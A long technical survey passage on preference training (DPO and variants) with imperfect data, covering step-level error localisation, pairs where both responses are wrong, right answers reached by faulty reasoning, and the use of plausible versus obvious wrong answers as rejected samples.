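RISE gained 7.7 points on MATH, 6.0 of which came from ordinary pairs of complete solutions. Whole-response DPO even scored higher on MATH than Step-DPO, which is hard to reconcile with the failure of standard pairs in the experiments by Setlur and colleagues. The Step-DPO model learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, but it does suggest that penalizing sound steps is often tolerable. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RISE raised GSM8K from 84.0 to 87.9 and MATH from 48.3 to 51.0, and the edited pairs contributed 1.1 points on each. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2, RISE reached 69.8 on MATH, a point below Step-DPO.

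Training on the edited pairs changed which mistakes remained. GPT-4o classified the first error in each wrong solution to a MATH problem, and the researchers checked 50 of these classifications by hand and found 46 correct. RISE reduced substitution errors and missing terms, whereas standard DPO did not. Misunderstandings of the problem became more common with both methods, though the increase was slightly smaller with RISE. Training on small slips evidently affects mainly slips of the same kind.

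Xu and colleagues also varied the kind of injected error. Training on a random mixture of errors gave a score of 59.9 on MATH, compared with 59.0 for mostly miscalculations, 58.7 for mostly missing terms and 58.6 for mostly wrong substitutions. On GSM8K the four scores lay between 87.8 and 88.4. The three specialized data sets' MATH scores are too close together to rank, but all were nearer to the 58.2 reached without edited pairs than to the mixture's score. Variety seems to have mattered more than choosing the right kind of error, even though miscalculations made up about 60% of the model's mistakes. Using more edited pairs per problem lowered the Qwen model's accuracy, so adding pairs was not a substitute for varying the errors.

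### True sentences in a false text

Factual writing has a similar problem. A rejected biography with three false sentences may also contain seven true ones, but the rejected label applies to all ten. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) excludes sentences with misleading labels from the loss.

Mask-DPO sampled several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and an annotation model, ANAH-v2, marked each sentence as true or false. The answer with the largest share of true sentences became the chosen response, and the one with the smallest share became the rejected response. The DPO score of a response is a sum over its sentences, so some can easily be left out. Mask-DPO counts only the true sentences in the chosen response and only the false ones in the rejected response.

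Mask-DPO changes how training treats text that both responses share. In plain DPO, if both responses open with the same sentence, its contributions to the loss cancel. If that sentence is false, Mask-DPO removes it from the chosen side and keeps it on the rejected side, so its probability falls. It does the reverse for a true sentence, which becomes more probable. Labeling individual sentences can therefore correct a shared mistake that an ordinary preference pair can't, as long as the annotator recognizes it.

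The training set had 8,046 questions and the test set had 177, on different topics. Gu and colleagues had used ANAH-v2 both to build the pairs and to score the answers, so they scored the answers again with FactScore, which breaks a text into separate facts and checks each one.

| Training | True sentences (ANAH-v2) | True facts (FactScore) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Plain DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% |
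| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The gain from masking shrinks from 9.1 points to 2.1 on the independent measure, but the gain from plain DPO shrinks in about the same proportion, so masking accounts for roughly a third of the total improvement on either measure. The plain DPO and Mask-DPO figures are averages over five runs, which makes the difference between them less likely to be due to chance. The figures for the untrained model come from a single run.

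On biographies, which the training data did not cover, Gu and colleagues raised the share of true facts from 30.3% to 39.4%. False facts per answer fell from an average of 31.6 to 15.2, but true facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Part of the improvement therefore comes from making fewer claims rather than from greater knowledge, though a reader who wants few errors will accept this.

The source of the answers mattered more than the mask. Answers from a different model, InternLM2-7B, brought the ANAH-v2 score to only 59.4%. In another variant, Llama could consult a reference document while writing the chosen answers but not the rejected ones. The chosen answers should have been more accurate, yet the score fell to 39.4%, below that of the untrained model. Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts caused the drop. Precise sentence labels evidently can't make up for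 pairs that differ systematically in some other way.

### Keeping the sound part of a failed attempt

If failed solutions contain so much sound reasoning, a model might learn from them directly. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, tested this with supervised fine-tuning instead of preference training. They collected reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, then trained other models to imitate either the traces with correct final answers or those with wrong ones. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B.

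| Traces for training | Mathematics | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| Mathematics, correct | 53.5 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Mathematics, wrong | 53.5 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| MMLU, correct | 50.4 | 65.0 | 57.3 |
| MMLU, wrong | 54.1 | 62.2 | 58.0 |

Models trained on wrong mathematics traces did as well in mathematics as models trained on correct ones, and much better in other subjects. Across five models, the advantage on general reasoning averaged 12 points. Tian and colleagues argue that wrong traces are more varied and keep a model from settling into a few solution patterns. They observed that models trained on wrong traces produced less predictable output while reasoning and used words like "wait" and "maybe" more often.

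The paper's own error analysis suggests a less surprising explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted 3,660 of the wrong mathematics traces by type of error and attributed 2,599 of them (71%) to grading faults, meaning that the answer key was wrong or the program had failed to read a correct answer. Most of the "wrong" traces may therefore have been right. The two groups could still differ in other ways, such as in how hard the problems were, and this could account for the better transfer.

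The MMLU traces make a fairer test, because only 23% of the wrong ones were classified as grading faults. The advantage of wrong traces over correct ones on mathematics averaged 2 points across the five models and vanished for the two largest. Still, imitating wrong traces brought Qwen2.5-7B most of the way to the general-reasoning score it reached with correct ones. Some of that gain probably comes from learning to reason at length before answering, which a model can learn equally well from right or wrong traces.

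A mistake can leave the rest of a solution intact. In one trace, the model misread a graph's scale, taking each unit as 40 miles instead of 20, so it found a distance of 320 miles in five hours and a speed of 64 miles per hour, twice the correct value. Everything after the misreading was consistent with it, including several arithmetic checks. Rejecting the whole trace would penalize those checks along with the misreading.

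*Recycling Failures* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sound part of a failed attempt and replaces the rest. Its method, SCOPE, is used in a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each problem several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the group's average. A process reward model scores the steps of the failed attempts. SCOPE picks an attempt with a long stretch of sound steps and a typical length, keeps everything before the first step that scores below 0.5, and has a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write the rest. Training then reinforces the kept steps and teaches the model to imitate the new ending.

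In the shopping example, SCOPE would keep the two steps that work out the prices of the pens and notebooks, and have the teacher continue with the total. This makes those steps more likely instead of less likely, as whole-response DPO would. If only one attempt at a problem failed, SCOPE does not repair it, because that would leave no failed attempts for comparison.

SCOPE averaged 46.6% on six mathematics benchmarks and 53.4% on three tests from other fields, and its solutions were 13.5% more diverse than those from the same training without repairs. Ren and colleagues attribute the gains to reusing nearly correct solutions. But a much stronger model wrote the repaired endings, so some of the gains may come from imitating that model.

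### Finding the faulty step

All these methods except RISE need something to judge steps or sentences, and a wrong judgment can do more harm in a narrow loss than in a broad one. Suppose an annotator misses the wrong total in the shopping problem and marks step 4 as the first error. Step-DPO then treats "12 + 30 = 32" as part of the correct opening, which cancels out of the loss, and puts the whole penalty on a correct subtraction. If the annotator blames step 2 instead, the pair ends before the real error and penalizes "6 × 5 = 30". Whole-response DPO spreads its penalty thinly across the solution, but always includes the real error.

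In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how hard the judgment is for current reasoning models. Like Setlur and colleagues, they estimated the probability of success after each step by sampling continuations. With 16 continuations at each point, only 2.3% to 24.0% of the changes in that probability from one step to the next were distinguishable from chance, depending on the model.

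The difficulty is statistical. To detect a difference Δ between two success rates near p with the usual thresholds (5% significance and 80% power), one needs about

n ≈ 15.7 · p(1 − p) / Δ²

continuations at each point. In a solution that the researchers examined closely, the average change per step was about 0.05. For success rates near one half, this requires roughly 1,600 continuations before and after every step. With only 16, the smallest change that one can detect reliably is about 0.5. The slip in the shopping problem, which lowered the success rate by 0.85, would be easy to find. But the solution that Xiong and colleagues examined slid from a success rate of 0.89 to 0.19 without any single step that the data could identify as the cause.

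Step-level methods may have looked so promising in 2024 because their test problems were short and a model that made a slip often couldn't recover. Current reasoning models write much longer solutions and often go back to correct themselves, so a wrong step may do little lasting harm and a failure may build up gradually. Which step counts as the "first wrong step" then depends partly on how the term is defined.

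Developers often work with fewer samples than Xiong and colleagues did. For its Step-DPO comparison, *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used step labels based on eight sampled continuations. Those labels show whether the model can still succeed after a step, which is easier to determine because it doesn't require estimating a small difference. But a wrong step can pass this test if the model usually repairs it, and a sound step can fail if the problem is very hard.

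Trained process reward models aren't a dependable substitute. When Xiong and colleagues used one to pick the best of eight complete solutions from Qwen3-14B, accuracy on five sets of competition problems was 54.6%, against 54.5% for a single attempt. Taking the most common answer among the eight gave 62.4%. A model that judged steps well should have done better, even though picking a complete solution is a different task from locating its first error.

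Bad estimates of a step's value can also reinforce themselves. Setlur and colleagues describe a misleading step that appears in most of a model's solutions, including those that reach the correct answer. Sampling continuations will then give the step a high value, training will make it more common, and the next estimate will be even higher.

Xiong and colleagues dealt with uncertain step judgments by labeling only the steps where their samples gave a clear result. They measured the loss at each step from the start of the problem rather than from the previous step, because accumulated losses are easier to detect. They labeled the step where the loss clearly passed a threshold as bad, and the earlier steps where it was clearly still below the threshold as good. They left out everything after the bad step. They used these labels to train a small add-on to each model that decides whether to keep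 a step or try again while the model is solving a problem.

With further training on final answers, the add-on raised average accuracy by 5.4 to 10.1 points on the three models tested. For Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 64.6%, but only to 57.1% when the later low-scoring steps were also labelled as bad. Those steps often did no damage themselves and had a low chance of success only because of an earlier error, like the two subtractions after the wrong total. The experiment trained a judge of steps and left the language model itself unchanged, so the size of the drop may not carry over to DPO. But a whole-response loss has the same flaw as the labels that lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, because it penalizes everything that follows an error.

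## Pairs in which both responses are wrong

A preference label records only which of two responses is better, so the chosen response can contain mistakes too. What the model learns from the pair then depends on whether the rejected response makes the same mistakes or different ones. When a program checks only the final answer, the chosen response can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

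### The same mistakes and different mistakes

The annotation guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open data set of about 40,000 pairs ranked by people, include an example in which both responses contain mistakes. The question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response answers that Spain won on 13 July in Munich, the other that England won on 14 July in Berlin. Spain won, on 14 July in Berlin. The guidelines rank the response that names Spain higher, although it contains two mistakes and the other contains one, because the user asked about the winner.

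The ranking is sensible, but training on this pair has a side effect. The table uses the linear reward model from the first worked example, with one feature each for the correct winner, date and city. It shows one training step on this pair and one on a variant in which the rejected response gives the same wrong date and city as the chosen one.

| Chosen | Rejected | Difference (winner, date, city) | New weights |
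|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 13 July, Munich | England, 14 July, Berlin | 1, −1, −1 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Spain, 13 July, Munich | England, 13 July, Munich | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 |

After training on the original pair, the reward model gives the chosen response 0.5 and a fully correct answer −0.5, because it has learned to reward the wrong date and city as well as the right winner. After training on the variant, it gives both answers 0.5, because the mistakes shared by the chosen and rejected responses cancel, as the false claim F did in the earlier example. The variant is therefore the safer pair to train on, even though its rejected response is worse.

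Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, give an example from programming. The task is to return the largest number in a list, max(xs), and a rejected response of max(0, max(xs)) differs from the correct program only in returning 0 when every number is negative. Suppose instead that both responses make this error, with max(0, max(xs)) chosen over max(0, min(xs)). The pair teaches the model to look for the maximum, but does not discourage it from returning 0 for a list of negative numbers.

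Under DPO, "Munich" may not cancel completely in the variant, for the same reason as the false conversion in the train example. Some remedies for likelihood displacement weaken the cancellation further, because they give the chosen response more weight than the rejected one. With its factor f at 0.9, DPO-Shift leaves a tenth of the upward push on anything the two responses share. Adding an imitation term, with β at 0.1 and α at 1, leaves about 95% of that push at the start of training. A developer who adopts such a loss has more reason to check the chosen responses, since the model will learn mistakes that would mostly cancel under plain DPO.

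When both answers in a pair are wrong, the preferred one is not necessarily less wrong. *LookAlike* (2025) presents a method for writing the wrong options in multiple-choice mathematics questions. In the baseline it builds on, the preferred response in each pair is the wrong answer that a named error would produce, and the rejected response is a wrong answer that comes from a different error. If the named error is adding numerators and denominators separately, then 2/5 is preferred to 1/6 as an answer to 1/2 + 1/3. These pairs teach the model which mistake to make, as intended.

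### Training on wrong answers only

In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a model on pairs in which both responses were wrong, and it gave more correct answers afterwards. They intended the method for problems whose answers nobody knows, but tested it on four tasks with known answers so that they could measure how wrong each response was.

Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each wrote ten answers per question. The team discarded the correct ones and tried five ways of ranking the rest without using the known answers. Preferring the longer answer picked the less wrong one, by the team's measure, slightly less often than guessing would. Preferring the answer that a model gave more often was right in about 56% of pairs, and token probabilities did about as well at best. Direct comparisons by GPT-4o were right 56.2% of the time, or 62.4% when the team kept only verdicts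 that stayed the same after the order of the answers was swapped.

The best method was to have GPT-4o grade each answer from 0 to 5. GPT-4o ranked 64.1% of pairs correctly in the half with the largest gaps in grade, and 70.9% in the top tenth. It was much worse at ranking its own mistakes, with accuracy in the top tenth averaging about 52% over the four tasks, compared with 71% for the other two models' mistakes.

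Yao and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs per experiment. The table shows the version with the largest average gain in accuracy, which used answers from all three models and GPT-4o's top tenth. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Task | Score for a wrong answer | Right answers | Average score of wrong answers | Calibration error |
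|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | share of three blanks filled correctly | 55.5% → 56.5% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.235 → 0.273 |
| Biographies | share of facts that Wikipedia supports | 2.7% → 12.9% | 0.53 → 0.69 | 0.576 → 0.560 |
| Common sense (COM²) | plausibility according to another model | 66.9% → 67.7% | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.053 → 0.065 |
| Shortest path in a network | closeness to the shortest length | 14.2% → 30.3% | 0.75 → 0.84 | 0.649 → 0.522 |

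The remaining wrong answers became less wrong on every task. Accuracy rose substantially only for biographies and shortest paths. Most test sets had about 60 questions and one had fewer than 40, too few for a one-point gain to be meaningful. Calibration improved on two tasks and worsened on the other two. A version that used GPT-4o's direct comparisons of Llama's own answers improved calibration on all four tasks, by 0.094 on average.

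A calculation with the three blanks suggests why such pairs can help despite the side effect in the football example. Suppose a model fills each blank correctly half the time, independently of the others. We discard fully correct answers, pair the rest at random, drop ties and choose the answer with more correct blanks. For any one blank, the chosen answer is right and the rejected one wrong in 7 of 15 pairs. The reverse is true in 1 pair, and in the other 7 both are right or both are wrong. Pairs that favor the right filling therefore outnumber those that favor a wrong one by seven to one. If the ranking is right only 71% of the time, and its errors are random, the ratio falls to about two to one. But if the model always gets a particular blank wrong, no pair includes the right filling for it, and more data of this kind won't correct the mistake.

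Yao and colleagues found little sign that a more accurate ranking produces a better model, though this reasoning implies it should. Training on pairs ranked by the true measure of wrongness raised average accuracy by 4 to 5 points, compared with 6 to 7 for GPT-4o's top tenth. GPT-4o's pairs had larger gaps, at least by its own estimate, which may have made up for the errors in ranking. Some of the gain may also be unrelated to which answer was less wrong. Training on the same pairs with the labels reversed would show how much.

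Correct answers are still better training material when a developer has them. On Knowledge Crosswords, pairs with a correct chosen answer raised accuracy to 80.5%, while wrong-only pairs raised it to at most 62.7%. On shortest paths, wrong-only pairs built from Llama's own answers did better, bringing accuracy to 29.2% compared with only 15.3% for correct-over-wrong pairs, perhaps because the model found so few correct paths to learn from. The benefit also carried over poorly to two related tests that the training data didn't cover, where wrong answers became less wrong but accuracy rose by an average of only 0.2 points.

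### Right answers reached by faulty reasoning

A program that checks only final answers can put an unsound solution on the chosen side. The rejected solution to the shopping problem has a wrong total and ends with 50 − 25 = 25, when the change should be 15 dollars. Suppose another solution is identical except that it ends with 50 − 25 = 15. The program accepts it because the subtraction error cancels the error in the total.

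If a developer pairs these two solutions, everything before the last number cancels under DPO, including the wrong total. The pair counts as a right answer preferred over a wrong one, but it directly trains the model only to favour "15" over "25" after "50 − 25 =", where 25 is the correct result.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often accepted solutions are unsound. Qwen3-8B attempted each problem up to eight times. A preference pair requires both an accepted and a rejected solution, so the team grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both. Three mathematicians with PhDs then checked 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group they came from.

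| Attempts needed | Unsound, according to the mathematicians | According to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | According to Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is unlikely to be. The figures leave out problems that the model always solved, so they apply to the chosen responses in preference data rather than to correct answers in general. Only one mathematician read each solution. In its case study, the team treats a solution that jumps to its answer without a derivation as unsound, so some of the 28% may be incomplete rather than false. Still, the language models that judged the same kind of solution caught well under half as many flaws in the easiest group, so a developer who relies on such a judge will miss most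 of them.

The rise with the number of attempts follows from Bayes' rule. Let α be the probability that the model produces a sound solution, and ε the probability that the program accepts an unsound one. The share of accepted solutions that are unsound is

(1 − α) · ε / ( α + (1 − α) · ε )

When ε is 5%, the share of chosen responses that are unsound is about 3% if the model solves the problem soundly 60% of the time, and 49% if it does so only 5% of the time. Sampling more often to get a correct answer to a hard problem therefore tends to add unsound chosen responses.

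The formula also shows why questions with few possible answers are risky. If unsound reasoning is no better than guessing, it reaches the right answer to a four-option question a quarter of the time. With α at 60%, 14% of a model's accepted solutions would then be unsound, rising to 25% for yes-or-no questions. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model, lists among its limitations that a program that compares letters accepts a correct option even when the reasoning behind it is illogical or factually wrong.

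In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge from screenshots whether an action on a phone had succeeded and helped with the user's task. Each response states the conditions for success, explains the judgment and ends with "Yes" or "No". For DPO, the team sampled five responses per case and sorted them by whether the final verdict was right, which gave 559 pairs. They didn't score the explanations, though they acknowledged that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. But DPO trained the model on every token of the response, and after a "No" the phone agent receives parts of the explanation as advice on what to do next. A chosen response with a correct verdict but a wrong explanation can therefore teach the model to give bad advice.

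We know less about how much harm such pairs do than about how common they are. When Rao and colleagues raised the number of samples per problem from 2 to 16, the mathematics average of Llama 3.1 8B after DPO fell from 21.7 to 20.7, as they had predicted, but Qwen3-4B's average rose from 56.7 to 57.8. In another test with the Llama model, they replaced a fifth of the answers in the key with "0". The model matched a false key 28.1% of the time with 16 samples and 4.3% of the time with two. Yet after four rounds of training, the 16-sample model scored 19.1 and the two-sample model only 12.7. The number of falsely accepted solutions evidently didn't decide these results.

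Their method filters out unsound solutions by removing the final answer and checking whether the model reaches it again from the remaining reasoning. This would probably catch the faulty shopping solution, since the model is likely to complete "50 − 25 =" correctly. It would miss a solution in which two errors cancel out before the final step. Without the filter, the Llama model's average dropped by 1.2 points. This is some evidence that unsound chosen responses do harm, but the filter also changes the number of pairs.

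### All four combinations of right and wrong

Lee and colleagues tested directly whether it matters that the chosen response is correct. They used Nemotron-4B's responses to 3,500 mathematics problems to build four data sets, one for each combination of correct or incorrect chosen and rejected responses. They then trained the larger Nemotron-8B on each data set with DPO. Before DPO, Nemotron-8B averaged about 71.1 on mathematics.

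| Chosen | Rejected | Mathematics | Science and other technical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 73.0 (highest) | 57.26 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 71.9 (lowest) | 57.09 |
| Correct | Correct | in between | 56.72 |
| Incorrect | Correct | in between | 56.63 |

Training on each of the four data sets raised the average mathematics score, including the one in which incorrect responses were preferred to correct ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness contributes to what the model learns but isn't the main influence, and that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning.

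The differences are too small to support much of this. The paper reports no repeated training runs, but the results of Rao and colleagues give a rough idea of the noise. Over three random seeds, the standard deviation of their mathematics averages ranged from 0.0 to 0.8 points and was typically about 0.4. If four runs differ only by chance, the gap between the best and worst is about twice the standard deviation, or 0.8 points here. Scores across Lee's four data sets spanned 1.1 points in mathematics and 0.6 in the other subjects. The two papers use different models and benchmarks, so the comparison is loose, but chance could explain most of the ordering.

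The improvement over the untrained model also needs an explanation. Lee and colleagues describe no ranking within the pairs of two correct or two incorrect responses. If they paired these at random, each kind of response was chosen as often as it was rejected, and DPO's optimum is then the reference model. Reversing the correct-over-incorrect pairs should also reverse the first training step, and the direction of change did reverse when Geng's team swapped the labels on Llama's own answers. One possible reason that every score rose is that Lee's team picked the best-performing checkpoint of each model shortly before training converged, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high. The learning rate was also very low, a tenth of the one that Rao and colleagues used, so all four models may have changed little.

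The experiment also doesn't isolate shared mistakes. It pairs responses by outcome, and two wrong solutions to the same problem may or may not share a mistake. The incorrect-over-incorrect set presumably contains both kinds of pairs, so we can't tell from its score what either kind teaches.

A separate experiment supports the emphasis on reasoning quality somewhat better. Lee and colleagues used pairs in which the chosen solution came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 3-billion-parameter model, and had a language model rate every solution on five qualities. For each quality, they then trained on the pairs with the largest gap. Step coherence, meaning that each step follows validly from the last, was generally the best or nearly the best criterion for selecting pairs. On hard mathematics problems, training on 5,000 selected pairs worked about as well as training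 on all 16,500, whichever quality they selected by.

The result doesn't show that step coherence in particular matters, though, because 87% of the 1,000 pairs with the largest gaps in step coherence were also among the top 1,000 for coherence of the overall strategy. Showing that selection helped would also require a comparison with 5,000 random pairs, since any 5,000 pairs might have been enough. For a developer with answer-checked data, the ratings may be more useful for finding chosen solutions that are right by luck, since the rubric penalizes unjustified leaps and unexplained numbers.

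### What data collectors do with such pairs

Wang and colleagues let annotators mark both responses in a pair as invalid instead of ranking them. The guidelines reserve this option for pairs in which both responses are so bad that there is no point in picking a winner. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team removed the pair if any of them chose the option. Even if each annotator has only a 20% chance of choosing it for a certain pair, three annotators will remove the pair about half the time and five about two thirds of the time.

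The option filters pairs by how severe their errors are, not by whether the responses share them. Two good answers with the same false date remain in the data, and so would the football pair, since the guidelines rank it. Annotators also rated each response separately and ticked a box if it contained incorrect information. Those ticks could identify pairs in which both responses had errors, but not whether the errors were the same.

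Pipelines that check final answers usually drop a problem if every sampled solution is wrong, because there is no correct solution to use as the chosen response. The mistakes that a model makes every time then never enter its training data. Rao and colleagues try to recover these problems by showing the model one failed attempt along with the right answer when both samples fail, and asking for a corrected solution. If the correction passes the filter, it becomes the chosen response. An error shared by both samples can then appear only in the rejected response. Showing the model its failed attempt seems to matter, because giving it only the right answer lowered the final average from 22.2 to 18.0.

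### Planting the same mistake in both responses

A search of the research literature found no experiment that puts the same mistake in both responses and measures whether the trained model makes it more or less often. The closest is the bold-heading experiment, though headings aren't errors. Training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the model's use of them almost unchanged.

*EAVer* (2026) offers a template for building the pairs. It describes a model that searches for evidence and labels claims as supported or unsupported. In each of its 794 pairs, the chosen response is a copy of the rejected one with only the wrong labels corrected, so any flaw in the searches or notes appears in both. About half of the pairs change a label from "supported" to "unsupported", and the rest do the reverse, so the model can't satisfy them all by always giving the same label.

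An experimenter could use the same copying method with two unrelated mistakes that the model sometimes makes, such as a wrong factor for converting kilometres to miles and a slip in addition. The slip would always be in the rejected response only, to give the pair a valid label. The conversion mistake would be in neither response, both, or just one. The theory makes these predictions for it:

| Conversion mistake in | Reward model's score for it | Frequency after plain DPO |
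|---|---|---|
| Neither response | unchanged | about the same |
| Both responses | about the same | about the same if it comes before the slip, possibly higher if it comes after |
| Rejected response only | lower | lower |
| Chosen response only | higher | higher |

Comparing "neither" with "both" matters most, because it would show whether a mistake shared by both responses is harmless. The comparison would need several seeds, new test problems, and a version of the loss with an imitation term, which should make the shared mistake more common.

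A simpler study could start from data like Lee's. Two wrong solutions probably share a mistake if they end in the same number, and probably don't if they end in different numbers. Training on each group of pairs separately, with a step-coherence rating to decide which solution is chosen, would give a first estimate of the effect of shared mistakes without the need to plant any.

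## Plausible mistakes compared with obvious ones

A rejected response can contain a mistake that the model would never make. Asked which substance is a compound, a model might well answer "salt water", which is a mixture, but it would hardly answer "is playing the piano". If "table salt" is the preferred response, the pair is labeled correctly with either of these as the rejected one. The question is whether the model learns more from the pair with the plausible mistake.

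### Wrong answers from the same question and from elsewhere

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, used both of these wrong answers. They trained two copies of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 6,615 questions from ARC, a multiple-choice benchmark of school science. One copy learned to imitate right answers and the other to imitate wrong ones. For each test question, they picked the option with the highest value of

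log P(option | copy trained on right answers) − log P(option | copy trained on wrong answers)

Suppose the first copy gives "salt water" a probability of 0.30 and "table salt" 0.25, so on its own it would choose "salt water", the wrong option. If the second copy gives them 0.40 and 0.10, dividing the first copy's probabilities by the second's gives 0.75 for "salt water" and 2.5 for "table salt", so the two copies together choose "table salt".

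| Training | Accuracy on ARC |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Right answers only | 66.3% |
| Right answers, plus wrong options from the same question | 81.2% |
| Right answers, plus wrong options from other ARC questions | in between |
| Right answers, plus text from an unrelated test | about 70% |

Most of the gain came very early. Going from 64 wrong answers to 128, which took eight training steps, added nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. A few hundred wrong answers can't contain much science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge and learned to separate it from what merely sounds right. Training on right answers barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. Training on wrong answers made right answers less likely, even though the training data contained none.

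The comparison favours answers from the same question, because they come from the same source as the options in the test. The second copy may have learned what test writers' wrong options look like, as well as which facts are false. This is a particular concern with HellaSwag, the other benchmark in the study, where accuracy rose from 84.7% to 96.3%. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong options, so recognizing machine-written text would help. The small gain from unrelated text may have a different cause. A copy trained on unrelated answers may learn mainly how common a phrase is, and subtracting its log-probabilities would then remove the advantage of common phrases.

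Like DPO, the method scores a response by the difference between two log-probabilities. But in DPO, a single model learns from both responses and then writes the answers. Here, each copy only learns to imitate, and the subtraction comes after training, so training can't lower the right answer's probability along with the wrong one's. The two copies also can't easily generate text together. The experiment therefore shows that plausible mistakes help a model recognize the right answer among several, which is easier than producing it.

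Some evidence suggests that rejected responses have less influence in DPO. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the DPO update into two parts, one that makes chosen responses more likely and one that makes rejected responses less likely. On prompts like those in the training data, the first part did the most to steer the model's answers, and the second had no clear steering effect. On other prompts, the second part did shape the answers, but only later in training.

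### Training a model to be convincingly wrong

In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tested plausible mistakes as rejected responses in DPO. They trained a model to answer mathematics problems with wrong solutions that read like correct ones.

They first trained a reward model to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Then they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with the usual goal reversed. The model attempted each problem eight times, and training compared the attempts with one another, as in SCOPE. The rewards were:

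- 1 + 0.5 · q + 0.5 · c for a wrong answer
- 0.5 · c for a right answer
- −1 for a response that breaks the format

Here q is the reward model's score, limited to between −3.5 and 3.5, rounded to one of 11 levels and rescaled to between 0 and 1. For the other term, c, a language model grades four things from 0 to 3: whether the steps are relevant, whether they support the conclusion, whether the response follows the instructions, and whether the text is free of repetition and mixed languages. c is their total divided by 12. The format check requires a readable final answer and actual calculations. Without it, the model could collect the reward for a wrong answer by writing an answer that the grading program can't read.

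The table applies these rules to the shopping problem, where the right answer is 15 dollars. The scores are invented.

| Response | q | c | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent solution that ends in 25 dollars | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.92 |
| Careless solution that ends in 25 dollars | 0.07 | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| Perfect solution that ends in 15 dollars | not used | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Solution without a readable answer | not used | not used | −1 |

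Any wrong answer in the proper format gets a higher reward than any right one, and more convincing wrong answers get higher rewards. The trained model then supplied the rejected responses for DPO on three other models, which had already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning. The chosen responses were each model's own correct solutions. For comparison, Di and colleagues also used ordinary wrong samples, selected only by their final answer, and wrong solutions from a model trained using a language model's judgments of quality. The table gives the published averages over five mathematics and two science benchmarks.

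| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary wrong solutions | Judge-guided wrong solutions | Plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 38.69 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 31.98 | 32.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 22.46 | 24.77 |

Plausible solutions had the highest average scores for all three models, but they improved on the model before DPO by only 0.46, 0.55 and 0.24 points. The published averages are too low because the sum of seven scores was divided by eight. Dividing by seven makes the gains 0.52, 0.63 and 0.28 points and leaves the order unchanged.

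The abstract gives a much larger figure, an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained by reinforcement learning. This figure matches the gap between 39.89 and 37.86, but not the gain over reinforcement learning alone for any of the models. The lower score is for the 7B model after further training to imitate wrong solutions, a method taken from Tian and colleagues. That extra training had made the model worse, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit.

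The small average gains also include losses on some benchmarks. The 7B model rose from 85.67 to 90.44 on ARC and from 11.00 to 14.67 on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. It fell from 42.67 to 40.89 on Olympiad problems, from 50.48 to 49.28 on AMC problems and from 39.90 to 36.36 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The 3B model also fell slightly on Olympiad and AMC problems, and the Llama model lost 2.4 points on AMC and 0.8 on ARC. Gains of half a point are weak evidence that plausible mistakes improve a model, because no repeated training runs were reported.

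The damage from ordinary wrong solutions is harder to dismiss, at least for the 3B model, which got worse on all seven benchmarks. Its GPQA score dropped from 32.32 to 21.21, about chance on four-option questions. The Llama model fell to exactly the same score. Perhaps both models stopped giving readable answers or kept choosing the same letter, which would be a different failure from poor reasoning. The learning rate was also high for DPO, and a lower one might have done less harm.

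### What made the solutions useful

A language model classified most of the mistakes in the ordinary set of wrong solutions as logical errors, such as a false premise or an invalid step. The plausible set contained mainly errors of knowledge, such as a misremembered theorem or a wrong definition in an otherwise orderly argument. Di and colleagues argue that errors of knowledge are harder to detect and therefore teach finer distinctions.

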